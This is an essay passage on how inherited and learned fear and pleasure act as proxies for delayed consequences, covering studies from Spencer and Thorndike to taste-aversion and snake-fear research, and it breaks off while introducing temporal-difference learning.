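# Hard-wired proxies for delayed consequences: how evolved fear and pleasure stand in for future effects

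## How a present signal can stand in for a later effect

A proxy is a signal available now that correlates with something an agent cannot observe now, such as an effect its act will have much later. The agent may be an animal, a person or a computer program. For example, someone who smells rotting meat feels disgust at once and leaves it alone, which prevents an illness that would have begun hours or days later. This works even if the person knows nothing about bacteria. A proxy is hard-wired if the agent inherits the link between the cue (the smell) and its value (bad), and learned if the agent acquires that link from its own experience.

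Agents need proxies because they have to act before the effects of their actions on fitness appear. Natural selection depends on fitness, which is an agent's expected success in leaving descendants; in a simulation, a score set by the experimenter plays the same part. Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, stress that the consequences that count are those for the lifetime reproduction of the agent and its kin. An act today may change that total next week or in twenty years. According to van Gerven (2017), in *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, an organism can neither sense nor control directly the causal links between its behaviour and its long-term survival, so it has to use something else to guide what it does.

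### Four ways to meet the delay

The oldest solution is a fixed reflex. In *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, Nesse and Ellsworth describe a rule that many single-celled organisms use to find food. The cell has a memory of about half a second, which lets it compare the current concentration of food with the concentration half a second ago. If the concentration has risen, the cell swims on; otherwise, it tumbles at random before setting off again. The concentration stands in for later growth and division. The cue, the response and the link between them are all in place before the cell's life begins, so the cell only has to detect whether the cue is present. This also makes the reflex rigid. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) gives the example of chickens that peck at small grains because these may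 be food, and argues that storing many such pairs of stimulus and response would place heavy demands on a genome.

On Rolls's account, genes specify which stimuli are rewarding or punishing, perhaps a hundred of them, and leave the animal free to learn any action that obtains the rewards or avoids the punishments. His test for this freedom is whether an experimenter can train a rat to raise its tail for food and can also train it to lower its tail for the same food. If both work, the sight of food is not tied to a fixed movement. The animal inherits a liking for sweetness and an aversion to pain, but it must learn how to get sweet things and escape painful ones. It can learn this quickly because the taste or pain follows the act within moments. The later effect, such as nourishment or an infected wound, plays no part in its learning.

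With learned prediction, each animal must discover for itself which signals predict which effects. Rolls describes an animal short of some nutrient that meets a new food containing it. At first the animal may well choose other foods. Some time after it eats the new food, its bodily state improves, it associates the improvement with the taste, and from then on it picks that food. This kind of learning works only if the animal survives the consequence, and if the consequence follows the act soon enough for the animal to link the two. Nesse and Ellsworth remark that a rabbit without an innate fear of foxes has a disorder that is often fatal. They also show that inheritance and learning mix, since primates have no innate fear of snakes but learn to fear them more easily than they learn to fear most things, and unlearn that fear more slowly.

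Explicit foresight requires the most knowledge. Before acting, the agent must know, or be able to work out, what leads to what and how likely each step is. Rolls describes a chain of "if … then" steps that lets a person put off one reward to reach a larger one, and he ties this ability to language-like processing in humans and perhaps some related species. Foresight lets an agent avoid a poison without having to eat it first, but does not by itself give the agent a reason to care about the outcome. To explain that motivation, Rolls proposes that the goals defined by genes also feel pleasant or unpleasant to the reasoning system. A person can still choose against those goals, for example by deciding not to have children in order to devote their life to science or music.

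These solutions coexist in one animal. Rolls describes the routes to action as a hierarchy in which evolution added new levels while the older ones kept working. A person therefore pulls a hand off a hot stove by reflex, innately dislikes the burn, learns to fear the sight of the stove, and plans ahead by buying an oven glove.

### Rewards, values and discounting

The precise vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that turns what the agent senses or does into a number, the reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues match this number to what psychologists call primary reward, a positive or negative signal that drives learning without itself having been learned. A secondary reward is a signal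 that has come to drive learning because it predicts a primary one. For example, the sight of a food becomes a secondary reward after it has regularly come before the flavour.

A value function is an agent's estimate of the total reward it can expect from a given state onwards. The agent improves each estimate by correcting it in light of what happens next. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … have a total value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight. An agent with γ at 0 is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate signal.

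In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish two searches that happen at once. The search for a good reward function runs over many lifetimes and picks up what the agents' environments have in common, while each agent searches for a good value function in its own environment. In one of their simulations, every world had food in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied between worlds. An agent's fitness rose with each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be the right size, because agents that found quenching their thirst too rewarding neglected to eat.

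The reward an agent works for can therefore differ from the fitness that shaped it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness, so alignment depends on both the agent and its world. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that even if reproduction is the single objective of evolution, it is not a primary reinforcer for the organism, which responds to features that tended to lead to reproduction.

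Singh, Lewis and colleagues use curiosity to show how an observer can tell an inherited, or primary, reward from a learned, or secondary, one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have noticed that exploring leads to food or comfort. A secondary reward also fades unless the thing it predicts keeps turning up, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without this renewal. Both observations suggest that exploring is a primary reward. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in adults. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) traces adult reward functions to the genome through development and experience, with secondary rewards that depend heavily on the environment but stay within limits set by the primary ones.

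### Drives, emotions and reward signals

Everyday speech doesn't distinguish drives from reward signals. A drive is a state of need, such as hunger. The psychologist Clark Hull held that a bodily deficit energises behaviour and that reducing the deficit rewards the behaviour that came before. A reward signal is narrower, an event in the nervous system (or a number in a program) that strengthens or weakens a tendency to act.

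Rolls collects evidence against Hull's theory that reward comes from relieving a need. A drop of food on the tongue is a powerful reward, while food placed directly in the stomach relieves hunger but rewards an animal only a little. The reward signal is the taste, which comes before the relief, and hunger sets how rewarding the taste is.

Cosmides and Tooby define an emotion as a program that coordinates many other programs. In their example, when a person alone at night hears what might be a predator, their hearing sharpens, their threshold for alarm drops, hunger and pain recede, places to hide come to mind, and their heart rate changes. An aversive signal is one part of that state. Rolls defines emotion differently, as the state that follows when a reward or punisher arrives or fails to arrive, and calls the state of working towards it "motivation". If fruit juice worth 1 comes with probability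 0.5, the motivational value beforehand is 0.5, and the emotional value afterwards is 1 if the juice comes and 0 if it doesn't.

Neither definition depends on whether the agent is conscious. Rolls notes that in learning theory a punisher only has to make the preceding response less frequent, and need not feel like anything. Cosmides and Tooby don't require subjective experience for fear, partly because people sometimes act afraid while denying that they are. Defined by function, fear is a state that turns an agent away from a cue, and pleasure is a state that draws it toward one. A simulated creature can have both in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

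### A worked example

An agent finds a bitter fruit. Eating it adds 2 units of fitness now, but with probability 0.5 the fruit is toxic and reduces fitness by 10 units three days later. The expected value of eating is 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so the agent should not eat it. A myopic agent counts only the immediate 2 units, so it keeps eating these fruits and loses an average of 3 units on each one.

If the same agent inherits an aversion to bitterness of size *a*, triggered by the first lick, its immediate signal for eating becomes 2 − *a*, and it walks away when *a* is larger than 2. An aversion of 5 equals the expected harm, so the immediate signal is −3, which is the true expected value. The agent walks away even though it is as myopic as before and knows nothing about the third day.

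For this one fruit, an aversion of 2.1 works as well as an aversion of 5, but the two can lead to different choices when the gain varies. If the agent is starving and the fruit is worth 6 units to it, eating has an expected value of +1. An agent with an aversion of 5 eats, while one with an aversion of 7 wrongly refuses. If the gain is 3, the expected value is −2, and an agent with an aversion of 2.1 eats at an expected loss. In general, eating is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its size. The agent eats when the gain exceeds *a*, so it chooses correctly for every possible gain only if *a* equals the expected harm. A signal also does better than a reflex when the gain varies, since an agent that spat out everything bitter would refuse the fruit even when starving. Rolls makes the related point that different rewards must lie on a common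 scale if food, water and safety are to compete for the next action, and that evolution has to set their sizes.

If the risk then falls to 0.05, perhaps because a harmless variety of the plant has spread, eating is worth 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.5, and an aversion of 0.5 would match the harm. But the inherited aversion is still 5, so the agent refuses every fruit and forgoes 1.5 units each time. Because it never eats the fruit, it gets no evidence that the risk has fallen. Eating breaks even at a risk of 0.2, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. The aversion protects the agent when the risk is higher than that and leaves it worse off when the risk is lower.

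Nesse and Ellsworth make the same calculation for panic, using invented figures. If a false alarm uses 200 kilocalories and missing a predator does harm equivalent to 200,000 on average, panic is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. For a cue at that threshold, 999 in 1,000 alarms are false even though the system is working as it should. They call this the smoke detector principle. Similarly, at the fruit's break-even risk, four in five refusals are of harmless fruit, so an observer who counted needless refusals would learn little about whether the aversion was a good one.

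The arithmetic makes two simplifications. It gives a loss in three days the same weight as a loss today, whereas a discount factor below 1 would shrink the expected harm. It also assumes that a large enough gain can always make up for a risk. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object to that assumption for living bodies, whose temperature, acidity and water content have lethal limits. They treat a drive as a limit to satisfy, and point out that the only best policy for a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within a fixed limit may be a random one, such as foraging with a probability of one half. No single reward number that the agent maximises on average can express such a goal. The arithmetic is a fair guide when the harm is an illness the agent can recover from, but a poor one close to a lethal limit.

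### Where the information about the delay lies

In a hypothetical population whose members inherit aversions of 0, 1, 3 and 5, those with 0 or 1 eat the fruit, fall ill half the time and leave fewer descendants on average. After enough generations, most of the population has an aversion above 2. No individual has to connect the illness with the fruit, and the aversion itself doesn't represent the three-day delay, the poison or the 0.5 probability. The result would be the same with a delay of three years, as long as the harm still reduced the number of descendants.

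Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection can make use of statistical relationships that no single organism could detect. Mutation randomly produces designs suited to different conditions, and those that fit the long-run statistics of the ancestral world remain. Their main example is incest. The harm to offspring shows up only as a difference in rates, which nobody could establish without a controlled study of many families. On their account, people avoid incest anyway because living together in the first years of life causes sexual disgust later. An individual must be able to detect the cue in such a mechanism easily and reliably, and over the period of selection the cue must have predicted the hidden fact that mattered.

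How finely selection can tune the signal depends on how much the ancestral gains varied. If every bitter fruit had brought a gain of exactly 2, aversions of 3, 5 and 50 would all have produced the same behaviour, so selection could not have favoured one over another. Only varied gains push the aversion towards 5. Cosmides and Tooby expect evolved mechanisms to be very well engineered for ancestral problems, which is a reasonable starting assumption where a problem recurred millions of times in many variations. Hamidi and Deacon are more cautious. They cite the economist Herbert Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to get by but generally do not optimise, and they add that chance drift and periods of relaxed selection also shape what a species inherits.

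## From 1870: pleasure and pain as guides, and the experiments that tested the idea

The idea that selection fits feelings to effects an animal cannot foresee is older than any experiment on it. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer published an argument for it in 1870 and restated it in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He defined pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to bring about and keep, and pain as one that it tries to get rid of. If harmful acts felt pleasant to a species and useful acts felt unpleasant, he argued, its members would persist in what harmed them and avoid what helped them, and they would soon die out. The species that remain must therefore be those in which pleasure, on average, goes with acts that sustain life. The process continues within a surviving species, because individuals whose feelings fit their circumstances better live longer and rear more young.

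Spencer supports the argument with everyday cases. Intense cold and heat both hurt, and long exposure to either kills. Eating gives most pleasure when the body most needs food. Very bitter plants are often poisonous. An animal of low intelligence cannot trace a long chain of effects, so these feelings are its only guide.

Spencer also limits the claim. Selection can fit feelings only to the surroundings in which a species evolved, which is how he explains why some animals die from eating poisonous plants. And a pleasurable act need only benefit the line of descent. In many insects the male dies soon after mating and the female soon after laying her eggs, so the urges to mate and lay eggs harm the individual but benefit its offspring. For humans, he also relies on the inheritance of changes that parents acquire through use. Later biology rejected that process, but his survival argument does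 not depend on it.

Pleasure seems to mislead drunkards and gamblers, and discomfort seems to be good for people who work on through exhaustion to support a family. Spencer replies to this objection that such cases only show that immediate, particular pleasures must sometimes give way to remote and more widely spread ones. The drunkard considers this evening's pleasure but not next year's misery. A person can correct this by looking ahead, but an animal without foresight can't, so how an act feels now has to reflect its remote effects already.

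Spencer argues that human feelings often mislead because people moved from small wandering bands to large settled societies, and he expects feelings to catch up in time. His explanation is a claim about mismatch, in which a cue no longer predicts the effect for which selection attached a value to it. But the survival argument does not guarantee that selection will keep pace with a society that keeps changing, and Spencer himself admits that each change in people makes further social change possible.

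### Do the feelings do anything?

Spencer's definition makes pleasure whatever an animal seeks. His argument therefore explains why animals tend to seek what is good for them, but not why these things also feel good. In 1890 the American psychologist William James used this gap to argue against the automaton theory, which holds that the brain produces both behaviour and feelings, and that the feelings cause nothing. In 1869, as a medical student, James had begun an essay defending the theory.

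If the automaton theory were true, a burn could feel delightful and breathing could feel like agony, and the body would still pull back its hand and draw its next breath. Selection could not remove such a mismatch, since the feeling would make no difference to survival. Yet feeling and benefit do match in nearly all the vital functions: suffocation, hunger, wounds and exhaustion are unpleasant, while food, rest and sound limbs are pleasant. James concludes that feelings must affect behaviour, which allows selection to remove mismatches. For example, an animal that enjoyed suffocation enough to put its head under water would die within four or five minutes.

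He grants many exceptions but says they involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal. Drunkenness, for example, is harmful and many people enjoy it, but few of our ancestors had the opportunity to get drunk. He cites the physiologist Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either be born hating it or have nerves that could tolerate it.

A defender of the automaton theory can reply that a law of nature might tie unpleasantness to whatever brain state makes an animal withdraw. Selection would then favor the brain state, and the right feeling would come with it. This reply is consistent, so James's argument does not refute the theory. But the reply leaves unexplained why the law matches feeling to function, and James thought his scientific opponents would be embarrassed to need such a ready-made harmony.

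Part of the reasoning holds under any view of consciousness. Selection can adjust a signal only through its effects on the agent's behavior. An inherited aversion that never changed behavior could have any strength, or be directed at something beneficial, and selection would not correct it.

James also explains why a flexible brain needs such signals more than a simple one. A simple nervous system reacts reliably to a few things and ignores the rest. A large brain can respond to very slight hints in its surroundings, so it is as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He compares its output to repeated throws of dice, and argues that feeling loads the dice in favour of the animal's lasting interests.

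### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike tested the idea by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when they worked a latch, and timing their escapes. At first a cat scratched and pushed at everything until it happened to open the door. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) states the law of effect: satisfaction that accompanies or closely follows a response strengthens the bond between the situation and that response, while discomfort weakens it. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the bond changes.

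As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, Thorndike's animals came to feel like making a certain movement in a certain place, without expecting anything to follow. Thorndike defines a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep, and an annoying state as one that it commonly avoids or leaves. Only observation can show which states satisfy or annoy a given animal.

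Observation led him to a less optimistic view than Spencer's. He wrote that what favours the life of the species often satisfies its members, but only as a rough rule. Overeating, excitement and drunkenness are powerful satisfiers of human beings, and many useful conditions leave people indifferent or annoy them. To explain this, he suggested that each nerve cell strengthens the connections that favour its own life processes at that moment. Learning would then benefit the nerve cells first, and the animal only so far as its body is arranged so that what is good for the animal is also good for the cells. People have to trick their own neurones, in his phrase, into letting them exercise when freezing or take quinine for a fever. He offered the cellular part as a guess and had no direct evidence for it. The structure of the explanation is still sound, because a learning process improves performance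 on its local measure of success, and the animal benefits to the extent that this measure tracks its welfare.

Thorndike uses four imaginary boxes to illustrate how delay weakens the law of effect. Their doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the last. He reports that an electric shock strongly affects learning if it comes as an animal starts down the wrong path, but does little or nothing if it comes ten or twenty seconds later. If nothing else affected learning, no animal could learn from an effect that takes hours, and only an inherited signal close to the act could stand in for that effect. But Thorndike also notes that some responses and situations seem to become connected more readily than others, a condition he found hard to illustrate.

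### Is the reward the relief of a need?

The law of effect leaves open what makes a state satisfying. In the 1940s, Clark Hull proposed that a state is satisfying when it reduces a bodily need. In Hull's theory, all motivation rests on a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and anything else that attracts or repels an animal does so through learned association with one of them. The theory is appealingly simple because it puts the reward close to the benefit, since an animal that works to relieve hunger is working for something very close to nourishment itself. Sweetness would be a secondary reward, attractive because it has so often come before a full stomach.

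The American psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested this in 1950 with saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Hungry rats given a saccharin solution as their only reward drank it eagerly and learned to take the arm of a T-shaped maze that led to it, although drinking it left them just as short of food. They kept working for it through many tastings that brought no food. A follower of Hull could argue that the rats had learned to like sweetness as pups, from their mothers' milk, but such a secondary reward would have faded over those tastings.

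In a companion experiment in 1951, Sheffield, Wulff and Backer let sexually inexperienced male rats run to a receptive female, then separated the pair before the male ejaculated. The males learned to run to her even though the encounter raised their arousal without relieving it. Singh and colleagues describe other results that are hard to reconcile with Hull's theory. Animals that are not hungry still prefer some foods to others, and a food's temperature and texture affect how much they eat. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window.

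These experiments show that relief isn't necessary for reward, though it may still be rewarding. Thorndike's point about delay suggests why selection would have attached the reward to taste. A rat tastes food within a second of biting it, but the energy arrives much later, after the animal has done a dozen other things. A reward that came only with the energy would strengthen the wrong acts. The risk of rewarding taste, as the saccharin experiment shows, is that something can taste like food without providing energy.

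### A signal attached to a cue

The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen found the same looseness in the instincts of wild birds and fish. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen and his co-workers offered chicks a series of models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. He called this a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that works better than the natural one.

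Other species behaved similarly. When an oystercatcher was given a choice between its own egg and a giant one, it tried to sit on the giant one. In the breeding season, male sticklebacks attacked crude lumps with red undersides more readily than an accurate model of a stickleback that had no red.

These animals respond to a few features that were enough to pick out a parent, an egg or a rival where their ancestors lived. They have no inherited picture of the whole object. Nothing in the past stopped the response from growing stronger beyond the natural range. If larger eggs within that range were generally healthier, selection favoured birds that preferred the larger of two eggs. No ancestor lost offspring by preferring giant eggs, because none ever encountered one. For the same reason, selection could not fix the exact strength of an aversion to bitter fruit when the gain from the fruit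 never varied.

Tinbergen measured movements, so his results bear most directly on inherited responses and only by analogy on inherited rewards. The chicks pecked at the rod, but the experiment does not show whether they would have learned something new in order to see it. The saccharin results are stronger evidence for inherited rewards, because the rats did learn something new to get the cue. The chicks' response is also less complete at hatching than it first appeared. Jack Hailman showed in the 1960s that gull chicks' pecking becomes more accurate, and more selective for a real parent's bill, over the first days of life.

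### Taste, illness and a delay of hours

John Garcia's experiments showed that rats can learn from delayed effects as well as immediate ones, so inherited signals are not the only guide to delayed effects. Garcia had noticed that rats exposed to radiation later avoided what they had been drinking at the time. In 1966 he, Frank Ervin and Robert Koelling reported that rats learned to avoid a saccharin solution if they were given a nauseating injection afterwards, even more than an hour later. In 1967 James Smith and David Roll made rats ill with X-rays and found an aversion after gaps of up to twelve hours, over two thousand times the twenty seconds at which Thorndike thought a shock had lost its effect.

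In their other experiment of 1966, Garcia and Koelling tested which cues rats would connect with illness. Each lick at a drinking tube gave a rat flavoured water and set off a flash of light and a click. The experimenters then made some rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride and gave others an electric shock to the feet. They later tested the cues separately, offering flavoured water without the light and click on some occasions and plain water with them on others. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but drank the "bright, noisy" water almost as before. The shocked rats did the reverse.

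The design rules out several easy explanations. All the rats had met all the cues together, so no cue had been paired more often than another. The light and click cannot have been too faint to notice, because the rats with sore feet learned about them. The flavour can't have been too faint either. Light, sound and taste all worked as cues, but for different consequences. The experiment isolated what Thorndike had called readiness to become connected.

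In 1982, Laura Gemberling and Michael Domjan found that one-day-old rats linked taste with illness and texture with shock, so the tendency does not depend on learning, over a lifetime of meals, that tastes come before stomach troubles. The strongest cue for illness also differs between species. In 1971, Hardy Wilcoxon and his colleagues made animals ill after a drink of sour, blue water. Rats later avoided the sourness, while bobwhite quail avoided the blue colour more strongly than the sourness. Quail find much of their food by sight and rats much of theirs by smell and taste, so selection would be expected to produce this difference.

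The rat inherits a tendency to link illness to taste, even when hours separate the two. It doesn't inherit an aversion to saccharin, which rats like until it precedes an illness. For one class of effects, this tendency solves the problem of delay, which had seemed to require a fixed signal. It can also make rats avoid harmless things. In every one of these experiments the drink was harmless and the experimenter caused the illness. Spencer had remarked in 1870 that children grow disgusted by the sweet things that adults give them with medicine. Ilene Bernstein tested this idea in 1978 by giving children an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before a chemotherapy session that causes nausea. They were later less likely to choose it than children who had eaten the ice cream without the drugs.

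### Signals complete at birth and readiness to learn

Fear shows the same two kinds of inheritance. Some fears need no experience of the thing feared. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister projected a dark disc on a screen above laboratory mice and expanded it quickly, imitating a diving bird. The mice had never been attacked by a bird, but they fled to a shelter or froze the first time they saw this.

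Mice avoid a compound from fox droppings even if they have never met a fox. In 2007 Ko Kobayakawa and colleagues destroyed the smell receptors in mice that send signals to the upper part of the olfactory bulb. The altered mice no longer feared the fox compound spontaneously, but they could still detect it, and they learned to avoid it after training that paired it with something unpleasant. The inherited value of a smell and the ability to perceive it therefore depend on partly separate pathways in the mouse.

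"Complete at birth" can mislead, because an inherited fear may appear only when the eyes or limbs have matured, and a fear that looks inherited may reflect experience of other things. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz reported in the 1930s that young birds took fright at a cardboard silhouette when it moved in the direction that made it resemble a short-necked hawk, but ignored it when it moved the other way and resembled a goose. Wolfgang Schleidt later raised turkeys without any experience of flying birds and found that they feared whichever shape they saw least often. The turkeys had inherited an alarm at things overhead and got used to the common ones. Wild birds see many geese and few hawks, so the same process would leave them more afraid of hawks.

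Monkeys' fear of snakes illustrates the second kind of inheritance, a readiness to learn a particular link. Wild rhesus monkeys are usually terrified of snakes, but those raised in laboratories will often reach past one for food. In 1984 Susan Mineka and colleagues let six young laboratory-reared monkeys watch their wild-reared parents react to a snake. Without being bitten, five of the six quickly became intensely afraid, and they were still afraid three months later.

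A monkey might learn to fear whatever frightens its parents, so that result alone does not show anything special about snakes. To test this, Michael Cook and Mineka edited videotapes. One group of monkeys saw another monkey apparently panic at a snake and stay calm near flowers. A second group saw the same panic, spliced so that flowers seemed to cause it, and the same calm near a snake. Cook and Mineka reported in 1990 that the first group became afraid of snakes, but the second did not become afraid of flowers. In a further test, monkeys learned equally well from snake and flower images used as signals for food, so the failure with flowers was not due to a general inability to notice or remember them. In related work, monkeys learned from such tapes to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

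A monkey that learns to fear snakes by watching other monkeys can acquire the fear where snakes are dangerous, without spending its life avoiding sticks and vines where they are not. How selection makes such a fear more innate or more dependent on learning is a separate problem. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what individuals learn can influence what their descendants inherit.

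### Is the fear of snakes innate?

Two of the accounts already introduced disagree about whether primates' fear of snakes is innate. Nesse and Ellsworth hold that primates have no innate fear of snakes but easily learn to fear them. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, lists the sight of snakes as a primary punisher and gives primates as the example.

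Infants provide the most useful evidence here, because few of them have encountered snakes. In 2009, Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed films of snakes and other animals to infants of nine and ten months, who did not react differently to the snakes. In a second study, they played a frightened or a happy voice with the films to infants from 7 to 18 months. The infants looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, as though they associated the two. Still photographs did not produce the effect, so movement seems to matter.

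Looking time can't distinguish fear from interest, so in 2016 Cat Thrasher and LoBue measured heart rate and the startle reflex in infants aged six to nine months. Frightened people usually startle more strongly. When infants watched a snake while hearing a fearful voice, they startled faster but less strongly than in the other conditions, and their heart rates were lowest. A slowing heart is a sign of attention in infants. In 2017, Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reported that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at pictures of flowers, and interpreted this as a stress response. But pupils also widen with interest, so the result is compatible with either fear or interest.

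Brain recordings support some early sensitivity to snakes. In a 2020 study, Julie Bertels and colleagues showed infants aged seven to ten months rapid streams of animal pictures while recording electrical activity at the scalp. Snakes produced a larger response than frogs or caterpillars, mainly over the back of the head, where the brain processes vision. In 2013, Quan Van Le, Lynne Isbell and colleagues had reported results from macaques that grew up without seeing snakes. Cells in the monkeys' pulvinar, a visual relay deep in the brain, fired sooner and more strongly for snakes than for faces, hands or simple shapes.

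Much of the dispute comes from treating two links as one. The first is between the sight of a snake and attention, and there is fairly good evidence that primates have it without experience of snakes. The second is between the sight and a negative value, and only this link would make the sight of a snake a hard-wired proxy in the full sense. The infants' heart responses and the laboratory monkeys' lack of fear suggest that this second link is learned. The infant studies cannot exclude a fear that matures after the first year without learning, but the monkey studies make this less likely, because monkeys that had reached adolescence still showed little fear until they saw another monkey panic. The present evidence favors Nesse and Ellsworth's view, and the entry in Rolls's list is too strong.

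### Genes for goals

That correction does not change Rolls's general claim that genes specify the goals of behaviour and leave most actions to learning. His list covers a wide range of goals. The table below gives some of its entries, with the effect that each cue stands for in his account.

| Cue | Value | What it stands for, according to Rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Reward when energy is low | Energy |
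| Salt taste | Reward when salt is low | Salt |
| Savoury (umami) taste | Reward | Protein |
| Bitter taste | Punisher | Possible poison |
| Tannic acid, found in old leaves | Punisher | A substance that prevents the absorption of protein |
| Smell of rotting | Punisher | A hazard to health |
| Sight of flowers | Reward | Perhaps fruit later in the season |
| Novelty | Reward | Possibilities not yet explored |

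Flowers would be the most striking proxy, since the pleasure would come months before the fruit. Rolls rightly marks this entry with a question mark, because nobody has shown that people who liked flowers ate better. The evidence is stronger for some entries than for others. Experiments such as the one with saccharin support the entry for sweetness, and taste preferences appear in early infancy. Rolls offers little more than a plausible benefit for others on the full list, such as the pleasure of solving an intellectual problem.

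The freedom of action comes from learning in two stages. In the first, something neutral, such as the sight of a fruit, becomes a secondary reward or punisher. The fruit then produces a state that motivates the animal to get it, and Rolls identifies this state as an emotion. In the second stage, the animal learns which action gets the fruit. Climbing a tree and paying in a shop both work, and neither has to be specified in the genes. The two stages also explain how the inherited value of a taste can serve an animal in surroundings its ancestors never saw, provided that the taste still predicts the same effects.

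Experimenters can test whether an animal is acting for the goal. They train it to work for a food, feed it that food until it is full, and then give it the chance to work again. If the value of the food controls the action, the animal stops at once. A heavily practised animal may keep working, in which case the response has become a habit that the situation triggers regardless of the food's current value. Reward value also falls selectively, so an animal that is full of one food will still eat another. Rolls suggests that this drives animals towards a varied diet. Animals therefore inherit something more like a rule for computing a value from a cue and the state of the body than a fixed number.

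Other researchers think that genes specify much of the behaviour too. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified seven inborn emotional systems in the mammalian brain, including fear, rage, care and play, by stimulating sites with electric current and observing the animals' behaviour. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, say these systems need no learning and come with characteristic behaviour such as flight or attack. The systems also act as built-in rewards and punishments. In Panksepp's early experiments, current at some sites made a rat attack another rat in a rage, and the rat would work to switch the current off. Current at other sites produced the quiet bite rats use to kill mice, and the rat would work to switch that current on.

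The two positions differ more over anatomy than behaviour. Rolls accepts some fixed responses, because a fast threat leaves no time to find a suitable action by trial and error. But he locates reward value in primates chiefly in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and regards freezing and similar responses as a poor model of human emotion. Panksepp placed the primary emotions below the cortex. Davis and Montag report that rats that lose the cortex soon after birth still play, and that in one study six of eight such females raised their litters. When Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch a pair of young rats for half an hour and say which had no cortex, most picked the intact one. These results are strong evidence about rats, but Rolls argues that the rodent brain organises reward quite differently from the primate brain, so they do not settle where inherited values are located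 in monkeys or people.

Both accounts allow unlearned and learned responses to mix in a single episode. Someone who disturbs a hornets' nest and gets stung runs at once, without having learned to. From a safe distance they note what the nest looks like, and after that the sight of one is enough to turn them back. Over a longer period, the response can change completely while the fear stays the same. Davis and Montag observe that our ancestors clenched their fists when threatened, and that people later learned to reach for a sword and then a pistol.

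## From 1959: signals that are learned from experience

A person who turns back at the sight of a hornets' nest is responding to a learned proxy, because the sight now carries some of the badness of the sting. Pavlov's dogs learned a similar link around 1900 and began to salivate at signals that came just before food. It is harder to explain how the early events in a long series gain value when only the last one brings any reward. An early working answer came from a checkers-playing computer program.

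### A program that corrected its own guesses

A game of checkers ends in a win or a loss after dozens of moves, and the result doesn't show which moves were responsible. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the engineer Arthur Samuel described a program that learned to score mid-game positions. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move and who controlled the centre of the board.

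To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best option. This gave a better-informed estimate of the current position's value, which the program treated as the correct answer when it checked the score saved at its previous move. If the new estimate was higher, the saved score had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised that score and less to those that had lowered it. If the new estimate was lower, it did the reverse.

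Samuel fixed the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces, so that the program could not change it. He noted that reversing its sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning would then only make it better at giving pieces away. The piece count was a hard-wired proxy for winning. The program chose its learned proxies from a list of 38 other features, using 16 at a time. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

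Some of Samuel's early attempts failed because the program's scoring didn't favor faster wins. With two kings against one, almost every move leaves a winning position, so a program that only checks whether it is winning can keep moving indefinitely without finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, which made a quick win score higher than a slow one, as a discount factor does.

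### The temporal-difference rule

Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studied the idea outside game playing, as a general way to learn predictions. His example is a forecaster who estimates each day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. The estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's forecasts against the weather. A temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday on Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast was higher. Since it makes corrections each day, it doesn't need to store the week's forecasts until Saturday.

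For an agent that collects rewards, the simplest form of the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

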